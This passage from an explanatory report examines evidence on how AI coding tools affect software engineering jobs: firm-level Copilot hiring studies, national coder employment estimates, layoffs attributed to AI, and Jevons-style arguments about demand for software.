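Extra software work would raise a firm's need for both junior and experienced engineers, so it can't explain why hiring of the two groups diverged. At least one of the other two channels must have contributed: Copilot saved more labour on the tasks juniors do, or firms moved tasks away from juniors. Earlier experiments found that such tools speed up beginners the most, but that doesn't lead a firm to want more beginners if it has a limited number of tasks for them.

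Raymond and Dillon suggest that the coding that junior engineers do is easier to separate from the rest of a job. A senior engineer can give a well-defined programming task to a junior colleague or to Copilot and check the result. It is harder to hand over the design of a system or responsibility for an outage. Reviewing AI-written code may also have taken up some of the time that experienced engineers saved, as it did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

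The researchers didn't observe how much software the firms produced, so they can't say whether any backlog shrank. Their results would fit a firm that kept its output steady and hired fewer people, or one whose output rose a little.

### How much of the hiring slump was due to Copilot?

Technical hiring at the firms also fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 to 39 hires a quarter. The match with Copilot's estimated effect is a coincidence. Only about half the firms had adopted Copilot by 2024, and interest rates had risen sharply since the boom.

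Raymond and Dillon give three estimates of Copilot's share of this slump. Applying the average effect of a review to every firm gives 10%. Counting only the firms that bought Copilot because of a review gives 19%. The share rises to 51% if every adopter cut its hiring as much as those firms did.

The last assumption is doubtful, because firms that bought Copilot right away may have used it differently from firms that waited for a meeting. The early buyers may have used it to expand, in which case 51% is too high, or their hiring may have fallen further, in which case it is too low. The paper acknowledges that 51% isn't a clean upper limit, which weakens its claim elsewhere that other causes account for at least half of the slump. The estimates behind all three figures are also very uncertain.

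### Large firms and early tools

The 29% figure applies to roughly a fifth of a group of large, old companies. Young firms may respond differently, since they have fewer established procedures and more room to grow, but it isn't clear that they have made up for the lost junior jobs. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* that researchers at Harvard and INSEAD found entry-level hiring was 15% lower at start-ups built around AI than at similar firms. That difference may partly reflect the kind of founder who starts an AI company.

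The tools have also changed a great deal. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and found that those who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Agents can take on whole tasks, including some that an assistant left to experienced engineers, so they could reduce demand for senior engineers. They could also make many more projects worthwhile. The method should work for agents too, because AI companies often sell new products to existing customers at scheduled reviews.

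Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond has received a Microsoft fellowship. Microsoft owns Copilot, but it isn't obvious which result the company would prefer, since a tool that saves labour appeals to buyers but attracts bad publicity if it shuts out graduates. The more practical concern is that other researchers would need GitHub's cooperation to check the results.

### Other studies of junior hiring

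*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that firms that adopted Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and that entry-level hires drove the increase. The study was by researchers at LinkedIn and GitHub, which also both belong to Microsoft.

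The two studies measure different things. For example, a firm that goes from hiring five engineers every other month to hiring two every month is more likely to hire in any given month but hires fewer people. Raymond and Dillon found no change in whether firms hired at all, only in how many people they hired. The samples also differ, with Baird and colleagues tracking tens of thousands of enterprises, according to probabl's interview with Carpanelli in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. Baird and colleagues describe their result as an association with adoption. Adopters were growing faster before they bought Copilot, so some of the extra hiring may have come from that growth. The review dates are therefore better evidence of the effect of Copilot itself.

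Two studies of the wider market found weaker demand for juniors. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examined more than 280,000 US firms and counted as adopters those that advertised jobs for people to introduce generative AI. Junior employment at adopters fell sharply relative to other firms from early 2023, according to an abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release.

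Both findings fit those of Raymond and Dillon, but a downturn in technical hiring could also explain them. That hiring was already falling when ChatGPT appeared, and firms tend to cut junior hiring more than senior hiring in any downturn. Comparing firms with different review dates helps separate the two explanations, because all the firms faced the same downturn. The three studies have different weaknesses, so together they are stronger evidence of a fall in demand for junior programmers than any one of them alone.

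These findings don't show how many people are out of work. A graduate turned away by a large adopter may join a smaller company or take an infrastructure job. But an adopter that produces software more cheaply may take customers from its rivals, which then hire less as well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll data from many more employers to show that relative employment fell among young workers in AI-exposed occupations, but the data don't record which firms adopted AI.

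## Programmer employment in the United States, and layoffs attributed to AI

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve Board economists, tracked US programming jobs using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. It found that the number of coders was still growing, but that the annual growth rate was about 3 percentage points lower than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

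### Who counts as a coder

US statistics separate "computer programmers", who mostly write code, from "software developers", who also help decide what to build. In 2022, programmers made up 0.29% of employment and developers 1.37%, so a headline about disappearing "programmers" may concern only about a sixth of the two groups combined. The programmer category was shrinking long before coding agents appeared, according to *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

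Crane and Soto defined coders by how important computer programming is to their occupation. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, rates this for most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5. They included occupations that scored at least 2.76, which leaves out computer managers, at 2.75. The group has about 5.7 million people, or 3.7% of US employment. Besides developers and programmers, it includes web developers, database administrators, physicists and people who program machine tools.

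O*NET doesn't rate the programming skill of software developers, the largest coding occupation. A model that estimated the rating from their official list of tasks gave 2.28, which would have excluded them. Crane and Soto read how developers described their duties in a census survey, saw that many wrote code, and assigned a 4 instead. The results are similar if developers are left out.

### What growth would have been

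Before ChatGPT's release, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year, compared with about 1.3% for all private employment. Since then, coder employment has grown by about 1% a year.

Some of this slowdown could come from trouble in the industries that employ coders. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and people spent less online as the pandemic receded. But a software company that shrinks for these reasons usually needs fewer accountants and salespeople as well as fewer coders. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how coder employment would have changed if coders had kept their share of the workforce in each industry.

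Suppose coders work in only two industries, with 400 at software consultancies and 100 at banks. Over a year, the number of other staff grows by 5% at the consultancies and 2% at the banks. If coders had kept pace, there would be 420 at the consultancies and 102 at the banks. That is 522 in total, a rise of 4.4%:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.4%.

If there are really only 510 coders, their number has grown by 2%. The other 2.4 points must be due to something that affected coders but not their colleagues.

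Now suppose the consultancies had cut coders and everyone else by 5%, while coders at the banks kept pace. There would be 482 coders, as the method predicts, so it would show no problem specific to coders, even though 20 had lost their jobs at the consultancies.

Crane and Soto tried the method on occupations whose history is well known. It attributed the decline in telephone operators' employment mainly to changes in that occupation, and the rises and falls in petroleum engineers' employment mainly to the oil industry.

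| Change in coders' annual growth after November 2022 | Before adjusting for industry | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −3.9 points | −3.2 points |
| Industries where over 10% of staff are coders | −6.2 points | −3.6 points |
| Other industries | −2.0 points | −3.0 points |

Industry conditions explain only about a sixth of the overall slowdown in coder employment growth, but more than two-fifths of the slowdown in coding-heavy industries. In other industries, adjusting for industry conditions makes the slowdown larger, because employment growth for other staff had sped up and coders did not keep pace.

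The overall estimate of 3.2 points has a 95% interval of about 2 to 4.5 points. Coder employment was already falling by about 1% a year relative to that of their colleagues before ChatGPT, so the 3.2 points measure how much an existing trend accelerated.

### The 500,000 missing jobs

The same paper is the source of an estimate that the United States has 500,000 fewer coding jobs than it would have had without AI. Crane and Soto started with 5.735 million jobs and applied a 3% annual loss for three years:

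5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³) = about 500,000.

The 500,000 is the gap between the actual number of coders and an estimate of what it would otherwise have been, not a count of coders who lost their jobs. The number of coders rose over those three years. Using the ends of the 95% interval instead of 3% gives a gap of about 340,000 to 740,000.

Crane and Soto say explicitly that their findings do not mean AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many people who would have become coders found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now use some coding. Higher productivity can also increase demand for workers elsewhere, an effect their method doesn't capture.

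Crane and Soto also derive a similar figure, about 475,000, from an earlier version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The match does little to confirm their estimate, because the 475,000 covers workers aged 22 to 25 in every highly exposed occupation, including customer service, while the 500,000 covers coders of all ages. Crane and Soto call the comparison crude.

### Why the timing doesn't prove the cause

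Employment of coders fell behind that of their colleagues after ChatGPT appeared. This is consistent with AI reducing the need for coders, but also with anything else that affected coders in particular from about 2022.

A change in tax law is one possible explanation for the slowdown. From 2022, American companies had to spread deductions for research and development over several years instead of taking them immediately. Developers' salaries typically count as research and development, so employing them became more expensive. Studies disagree on whether companies cut back in response. The slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less, so the change is less likely to explain the whole effect.

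Higher interest rates could also affect coders more than their colleagues. A software company that needs to save money may cancel a new product but keep selling its old ones. It would then need fewer developers but just as many salespeople, and the method would count the difference as a shock to coders.

The timing is also unclear. On a chart, the gap between coders and their colleagues widens noticeably only from the middle of 2024, which would fit firms gradually learning what AI could do. A formal test for sudden changes instead finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. GitHub Copilot already existed then, but Crane and Soto think the result more likely reflects the end of the pandemic than the arrival of AI.

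The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. However, they found no general slowdown when they applied the method to the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI.

Raymond and Dillon's comparison of firms with different contract dates is better evidence that AI reduced hiring, though it covers only large firms using early tools. In the national data, any such reduction has so far slowed the occupation's growth without reversing it.

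Slower growth also doesn't show that AI had already made coders more productive. Crane and Soto note that companies may have held back on hiring because they expected productivity gains, as the firms that adopted Copilot may have done.

### A gap among the youngest workers

The national total combines graduates looking for a first job with engineers with 20 years of experience. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) separate the two groups in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, using records from the payroll company ADP. Their August 2026 update covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

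Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by how much of the work AI could help with or take over. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. They describe young workers' employment in the exposed occupations as 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, because 89 workers for every 100 at the start is 19% less than 110.

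The 19% is therefore a gap, not a fall in employment, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

More experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the most exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They conclude that the effect on overall unemployment has been slight.

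The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers in exposed jobs left their employers fell at least as much as it did in other jobs, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it.

The exposed group includes accountants, receptionists and customer service staff, so the 19% figure is not an estimate for programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they exclude computer occupations and technology firms. A slump in the technology industry therefore can't explain the whole gap.

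Education might explain more of the difference. Before adjustment, employment growth among young people was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference is 9 points and is not statistically significant at the 95% level. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. AI may also be good at the kind of written-down knowledge that people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

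The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI already followed somewhat different trends during the pandemic. The researchers describe their findings as patterns rather than estimates of AI's effect.

### More job adverts, fewer young developers

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported in July 2026 that US software job postings had risen by almost 15% since February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code. Job postings overall fell by 7% over the same period.

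The increase started from a low level. Software postings had dropped by more than half during 2022 and 2023. By June 2026, they had recovered from about 63% of their level just before the pandemic to 72.5%, while overall postings were about the same as before the pandemic. *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*, Poleg's chart based on Indeed's data, shows that software demand was still much weaker than the overall market in mid-August.

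Guillermo Gallacher, who wrote the July analysis, calls the timing of the rebound "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", but adds that correlation doesn't imply causation. Employers could be hiring because agents make more software worth building, but a partial recovery from a deep slump could look much the same. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, and in the last year of that period, those occupations generally recovered most.

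The headline of Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) gives a 15% rise in software listings and a 20% fall in young developers' employment. Both can happen at once, partly because listings are attempts to hire, while employment figures count everyone who has a job.

Employment of young developers can also go on falling for some time after hiring starts to recover, because workers age out of the group. Suppose firms employ 100 developers aged 22 to 25. In a year, about 25 turn 26 and another 10 leave, so firms must recruit 35 to keep the group the same size. If they recruited 20 last year and 23 this year, hiring would have risen by 15%, but the group would still shrink by 12.

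The new adverts may not be for beginners. Indeed attributes 71% of the increase in adverts between May 2025 and May 2026 to senior roles and 37% to jobs with AI in the title, with some jobs counted in both. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software postings in April mentioned AI, and that developers without AI skills were finding it harder to get work.

The 71% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all software postings were for senior roles to begin with. If that share was already 71%, senior and other postings grew at the same rate. If it was half, senior postings grew about two and a half times as fast as the others. The figure supports the idea of a recovery for experienced engineers in particular only if the starting share was below 71%.

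Job postings are also an imperfect sign that an employer intends to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that AI led employers to create more postings that they were less serious about filling. The rise in software postings may therefore overstate the recovery in hiring.

### Block, Snap and Intuit

Payroll data show little sign of mass layoffs caused by AI, but several technology companies have mentioned AI when announcing large cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three cases from 2026 and argue that such announcements are mostly "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts it was making for other reasons.

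In February, Block, the company behind Cash App and Square, announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller and flatter teams, and pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. Later reporting found that Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who worked on Cash App, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She resigned despite being offered a 75% raise to stay.

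Takeda could see only part of the company, but the size of the cut, which she put at 40% of the workforce, also makes AI an unlikely explanation for all of it. To do the same amount of work, the remaining employees would have to produce 67% more on average. That is well above the 37% rise in median code throughput that DX measured among its customers' engineers, and many of Block's employees were presumably not engineers. Block may, however, have decided to do less work.

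Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. About two weeks earlier, an activist investor, Irenic, had published a letter calling for changes at the company as part of a campaign for lower costs. Snap had lost money in every full year since it listed its shares in 2017, and its share price had fallen more than 30% in 2026.

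The 65% figure doesn't show how many engineers Snap can do without. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI eliminates 65% of that work, it saves about a fifth of her time, minus any time she spends reviewing the code. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 150 of the cuts were in Snap's augmented reality division and covered many kinds of job, whereas AI should affect programmers throughout the company. This is some evidence against AI as the cause, but it doesn't explain the roughly 850 other cuts.

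Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced in May that it would cut about 3,000 jobs, or 17% of its workforce. It also announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and some news reports presented the layoffs as a move towards AI. The chief executive denied this, saying "none of it had to do with AI". He said the company had too many layers of management and was cutting jobs that mainly involved coordination.

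His denial deserves some of the same caution as Dorsey's claim, because chief executives may want to reassure their remaining staff or impress investors. But in this case journalists, not the company, credited AI with doing the work.

People can also lose their jobs because of AI without AI taking over their tasks. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, laid off staff after customers began asking AI instead. Companies that sell AI may lay off people in older parts of the business to hire for the AI business, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor interpret cuts at IBM and SAP. Engineers lose their jobs in both cases, but neither shows that a team with coding agents needs fewer people to do the same work.

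### The case for taking the companies at their word

Executives see plans, budgets and results from every team, so an employee's doubts aren't conclusive. Dorsey's reference to late 2025 also fits the data from GitHub and DX, in which output gains grew at about that time or soon after.

Overhiring and AI can both contribute to the same layoffs. A company that has had too many employees since the pandemic could have dismissed them in 2023. If its managers did so only in 2026, because they had come to believe that AI would let a smaller team cope, AI affected the timing and perhaps the size of the cuts. Press reports of financial trouble don't rule out such an effect.

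Narayanan and Kapoor say they found other explanations in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. However, they describe only a few cases in detail, and they are not neutral, since they have long argued that AI will change work gradually.

### What companies put on a legal form

Employers in New York must notify the state before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it. Its filing covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers in all the notices, or about 0.2%.

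Companies have good reasons not to tick the box, since the answer is public and could bring bad publicity, and they can plausibly describe almost any layoff as a restructuring. The true share is therefore probably higher than 0.2%. The notices also cover only mass layoffs, so they don't count the vacancies that firms leave unfilled, which is where the payroll data show young workers losing opportunities.

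Companies describe AI's role in layoffs very differently to investors than on official forms. In a survey by the website Resume Templates, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is viewed more favourably than financial trouble. If companies exaggerate AI's role to investors and play it down on official forms, neither source gives a reliable count of layoffs caused by AI.

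### Cutting jobs before the gains arrive

In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, published in Harvard Business Review in January 2026, 21% reported making large cuts to headcount in anticipation of what AI might do, and another 39% reported small or moderate ones. Only 2% reported making large cuts because of AI they had already put into use.

| Executives reporting large headcount reductions | Share |
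|---|---|
| In anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Because of AI already in use | 2% |

The survey covers many industries, and "headcount reduction" need not mean layoffs. The survey also complicates the idea of AI washing. If the executives answered honestly, their expectations about AI led them to cut jobs that no AI was doing yet. If they were repeating a convenient excuse, the 21% is too high. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, favours a version of the first explanation. He says that when he asks companies planning layoffs because of AI whether they have a working system ready to take over, the answer is no nine times out of ten.

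What happens next depends on whether the executives were right. Suppose a company has ten engineers who finish 100 items a month, and 100 new items arrive each month. It lets three engineers go because it expects the rest to become 50% more productive. If they do, the seven finish 105 items a month and the backlog shrinks by 5. If they become only 20% more productive, they finish 84, and the backlog grows by 16 items a month until the company rehires or takes on less work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the risk of having to rehire and link to the example of Klarna, a payments company that reversed course on AI in 2025.

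Other firms have produced more code without shrinking their teams. Replit and Anthropic both kept hiring, and Chen and Stratton found no measurable change in the number of engineers at the 718 firms they studied.

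## Cheaper production in the past, and the dispute over demand for software

Replit and Anthropic kept hiring. Whether other employers do the same depends on how much more software people would want if it cost less. Optimists about engineering jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, which comes from a book about coal.

### What Jevons claimed about coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would lead Britain to use up its coal faster, though many people there expected them to make it last longer.

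If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. In Scotland, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, but ironmakers' total coal use rose tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

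Jevons also describes an early steam engine that burned no coal because it wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. Similarly, the accounting company did no work on the export button during its two years in the backlog because building it would have taken too much engineering time.

Jevons conceded that coal use might not rise in every industry, though he expected growth in one to stimulate the others. His concession matters for engineers, who are interested in what happens to one profession.

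The paradox is about coal, and no conclusion about workers follows from it alone. If coal output doubles but each miner digs three times as much, the mines need a third fewer miners. Jevons discussed labour separately. He thought that machinery took away people's jobs "for the moment" but eventually created more work, and he mentioned, without giving figures, seamstresses who earned more once they had sewing machines. He also predicted that better engines would replace still more hand labour.

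Applying the paradox to software therefore requires deciding what corresponds to coal. If it is engineers' time, AI lets them produce more per hour, and the paradox would mean they work more hours in total. If it is computing power, its use can rise sharply while engineers' hours fall, just as coal use grew while steam engines took over manual work.

### Weavers, steelworkers and car workers

Bessen (2015) reports that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Employment can grow after a cut of that size only if output rises more than fiftyfold.

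His 2019 chapter reports that across the whole American cotton textile industry, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies that the labour needed more than tripled. Steel and car manufacturing also gained workers for decades while productivity rose quickly. All three industries later lost workers as productivity kept rising. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

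Bessen attributes the reversal to demand becoming less sensitive to price as people met more of their needs. Foreign competition also eliminated jobs, especially from the mid-1990s, but he thinks technology and changing demand explain most of the decline since the 1950s.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
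| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A 10% productivity gain would raise employment by about 11% at the 1810 elasticity for cotton, but cut it by about 9% at the 1995 elasticity.

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. His model tracks consumption per person closely, but consumption changed fairly smoothly over a century or more, so other explanations might fit nearly as well. All three industries became very large, which makes them a poor guide to how often cheaper production leads to growth. They also don't show when software employment might peak, since car manufacturing employment peaked nearly a century after textile employment.

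Growing employment in an industry doesn't protect everyone who works in it. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on British weavers. When power looms spread in the early 19th century, cotton output and profits boomed, but weavers' wages collapsed and stayed low for decades. Bessen's count of factory jobs leaves out hand weavers. He also notes that factory wages stagnated for decades and rose sharply only after technical skills and training were standardised.

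Bank tellers are a more recent example. Cash machines helped American banks cut the average number of tellers in an urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Bessen uses this to explain why teller jobs did not disappear. On these figures, the new branches offset most of the labour saved, and the number of urban tellers fell by about 7%.

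### Seventy years of cheaper programming

The first programmers wrote instructions in a form close to what the machine executes. High-level languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL, which appeared in the 1950s, let them write one statement in place of several machine instructions. A program called a compiler translated the statements into machine instructions. This cut the labour needed for any given program, but the total saving is hard to measure because programmers then wrote much larger programs.

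The number of programmers in the United States still grew, from almost none around 1950 to millions today, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They add that the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold and that a modern car runs on roughly a hundred million lines of code.

Bessen has more precise figures for recent years, which he calculated by dividing the inflation-adjusted output of US software by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, or about 150% over the whole period. Total output grew by about 9.3% a year. If that rate applies to the whole period, output rose about sevenfold and the number of developers almost tripled. Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50% improvement from AI would not also create jobs.

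One reason is that smartphones, faster internet connections and richer customers would have increased demand for software even if prices had stayed the same. Employers also had 22 years to find uses for the last 150% increase, whereas AI might deliver a 50% increase in two or three years.

The job also changed. As the previous section noted, the number of "computer programmers" was shrinking long before coding agents, while the broader occupation of software developer grew. People who only translated other people's designs into code were in a position more like that of handloom weavers than factory weavers.

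### Estimates of the elasticity of demand for software

Few researchers have estimated how strongly demand for software responds to its price, and the estimates below all use data from before coding agents became common.

Cette, Lopez and Noual (2004), in *Investment in Information and Communication Technologies*, used data from France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States for 1975 to 2001. They compared the amount of software in use, relative to each country's output, with the price of software relative to labour and other inputs. For each 1% fall in the relative price, software use relative to output rose by 1.98% or 1.74%, depending on how they allowed for technical progress.

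Both estimates are well above one, the level at which a productivity gain leaves the need for labour unchanged. But the researchers assumed that relative software prices in all five countries matched those in the United States, and they could not satisfactorily correct for errors in the data. Cette and colleagues also call such a high elasticity "necessarily temporary", because they associate it with the period when a technology is still spreading.

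Cette and Lopez (2012), in *ICT Demand Behaviour*, later found support for that view in information and communication technology as a whole. Across 11 countries, the elasticity fell from about 2 in the early 1980s to about 1 in the mid-2000s. Early price cuts brought the technology into workplaces that had none, while later ones mostly led existing users to upgrade. This resembles what Bessen found for cloth, but the estimate combines software with computers and communications equipment. The 2004 study found much lower elasticities for both kinds of equipment than for software, so software's own elasticity could have remained above 1.

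The most recent figure comes from The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled*, published in early 2026. In its analysis of official American data, a 10% fall in business software prices is associated with a 20% rise in spending. If the spending figure is not adjusted for prices, firms bought a third more software, which implies an elasticity of about 2.7. If it is already adjusted, the elasticity is about 1.7. The Economist calls the evidence limited, and the correlation may partly reflect other reasons for buying software.

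With an elasticity of 1.74, doubling the speed of coding in the earlier example, where coding is 30% of the work, would raise the need for engineers by about 13%. Yet the large firms that adopted GitHub Copilot after a contract review appear to have hired fewer engineers. Both results may be right, because Cette and colleagues estimated a long-term relationship while Raymond and Dillon observed only about a year. In that case, demand for engineers could fall at first and recover later. The elasticity may also have dropped since 2001, as it did for information technology overall.

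### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for engineers to hold up

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premises that demand for software is highly elastic and that AI can't easily replace the people who decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. If both are true, people who want more software will also need more engineers.

They give no estimate of the elasticity but contrast software with farming. Farm employment collapsed because people can eat only so much more when food gets cheaper. Software can help with nearly any kind of mental work, and people are already using AI to make small tools that once weren't worth building.

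To support the second premise, they describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Execution covers design and coding, which AI has already shortened. Deciding means working out what users need, what the market wants, what the company's priorities are and what regulators allow. Delivery includes testing, integrating and maintaining the software, and being accountable for it. All of this requires people to understand the code and the business.

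Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more of the decisions over time. They argue that once any company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. For example, an agent might choose which columns the invoice export should contain. The accounting company's rivals could have agents do the same, so its staff would compete on harder decisions, such as whether to offer payroll software.

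They also draw on *No Silver Bullet*, a 40-year-old essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks separated the accidental difficulty of programming, such as clumsy languages, from the essential difficulty of specifying what a program should do. Better tools reduce only the accidental part, so he did not expect any single technology to raise productivity tenfold.

Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes a similar change in engineers' work. AI increasingly writes, tests and debugs code, while engineers direct it, evaluate the results and correct mistakes. He calls the change traumatic for people who have to learn new skills, but doesn't think it means the end of programming.

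*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a small increase in releases, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence of human bottlenecks. But the paper's estimate of how poorly extra code replaces human effort is based only on autocomplete, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent could supply that effort.

### More software without more engineers

Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, accepts that cheaper code will lead to much more software but expects fewer developers, because software built with AI may not need a developer at all, whereas a new steam engine in the 19th century needed somebody to operate it. Schmidt, who coaches technology executives, has built a newsletter tool, a program for managing clients and several utilities for his blog, all for his own use.

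Schmidt also argues that many companies lack good ideas rather than developers. In Bessen's terms, such a company's demand is inelastic, because it has little else worth building when costs fall. A company can have a long backlog and still lack good ideas, since many of the items may be worth very little. But Schmidt offers little evidence for his claim. He mentions a freelancer who handles six projects at once, which doesn't show how many projects other companies would commission at a lower price.

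In *Jevons Inversion*, the blogger davidsj explains why people without engineering training could build so much. A program for one person doesn't have to support thousands of users, and it needs no sales team and little documentation. His example is a single-use script that takes seven minutes to make with an agent and replaces two hours of manual work. He expects less demand for developers who build similar applications at one company after another, but continued demand for specialists in databases, security and other complicated systems.

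A company can then use more software while employing fewer engineers. Suppose it uses 100 programs, 90 of them built by engineers. With AI, the total rises to 300, of which engineers build 120 and other staff build the rest. If each engineer is 1.5 times as productive, those 120 programs take as much labour as 80 did before, so the company needs 11% fewer engineers even though it has three times as many programs.

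Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people also expected FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL to let non-specialists program. That never happened, because the hard part was good judgement and accountability, not learning the language. They cite a study of open-source developers in which only 44% of agent-written code ended up in the developers' commits. When developers relied on agents without checking the code, their commits introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by humans alone. The developers volunteered to have their sessions recorded, so they may not be typical.

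The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because a COBOL programmer still had to specify every step exactly, while someone using an agent can describe the result in ordinary English and ask for changes. The security evidence is more relevant to software that handles customers' money or records than to a script that sorts one person's files. At the technology company that Ranganathan and Ye observed, engineers had to repair their colleagues' AI-written code, so software built by non-engineers can also create engineering work.

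The Economist gives another reason to doubt that companies will build most of their own software. American firms kept about 30% of their software investment in-house in the mid-1990s, and the share has since halved. A specialist vendor can spread the cost of a program over many customers, and most businesses would rather concentrate on what they sell.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they would "bet against" non-engineers taking over, but they do not claim to be certain. They say the distinction may be semantic if people end up combining programming with expertise in law or medicine, and that it is still unknown whether today's engineers will get those jobs.

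### Limits on what buyers can use

Limited attention could also hold back demand. As shown earlier, people did not spend more total time on new apps even as the number of apps grew. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for consumer software, where products compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention. They see more room for growth in business software, which can take over processes that people now do by hand. For example, a program can match payments to invoices overnight without anyone looking at it.

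However, Schmidt quotes Mike Grouchy's warning that companies could end up with more software than they can safely operate, secure and maintain. That would reduce demand for new programs but add to the work of looking after existing ones. The curl project shows that such work doesn't create many jobs unless somebody pays for it.

Buyers may also wait. The programmer Kent Beck compares cheap coding to deflation, in which people put off purchases because they expect prices to fall. Suppose a tool costs $12,000 to build today and will cost $6,000 in a year. If it would save the company $1,000 a month, waiting a year saves $6,000 but loses $12,000, so the company should build it now. If it would save only $300 a month, waiting loses just $3,600, so the company should wait. Falling coding costs could therefore keep low-value items in the backlog. Beck thinks the urge to experiment will often win,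 since trying an idea costs so little.

### If agents also decide and check

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in June 2026 that AI was still so unreliable that shipping critical code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a company's existence. By the autumn, colleagues at Anthropic were reverting agent-written code no more often than human-written code. curl's AI reviewers were also catching problems that people had missed, though Stenberg didn't think they could replace human reviewers.

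Narayanan and Kapoor regard badly supervised agents as newsworthy exceptions. Amplifying's figures suggest that merging code without a human reviewer is already common in open-source work, though the person directing the agent may have read it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody has good data on how often people use poorly supervised AI for high-stakes tasks.

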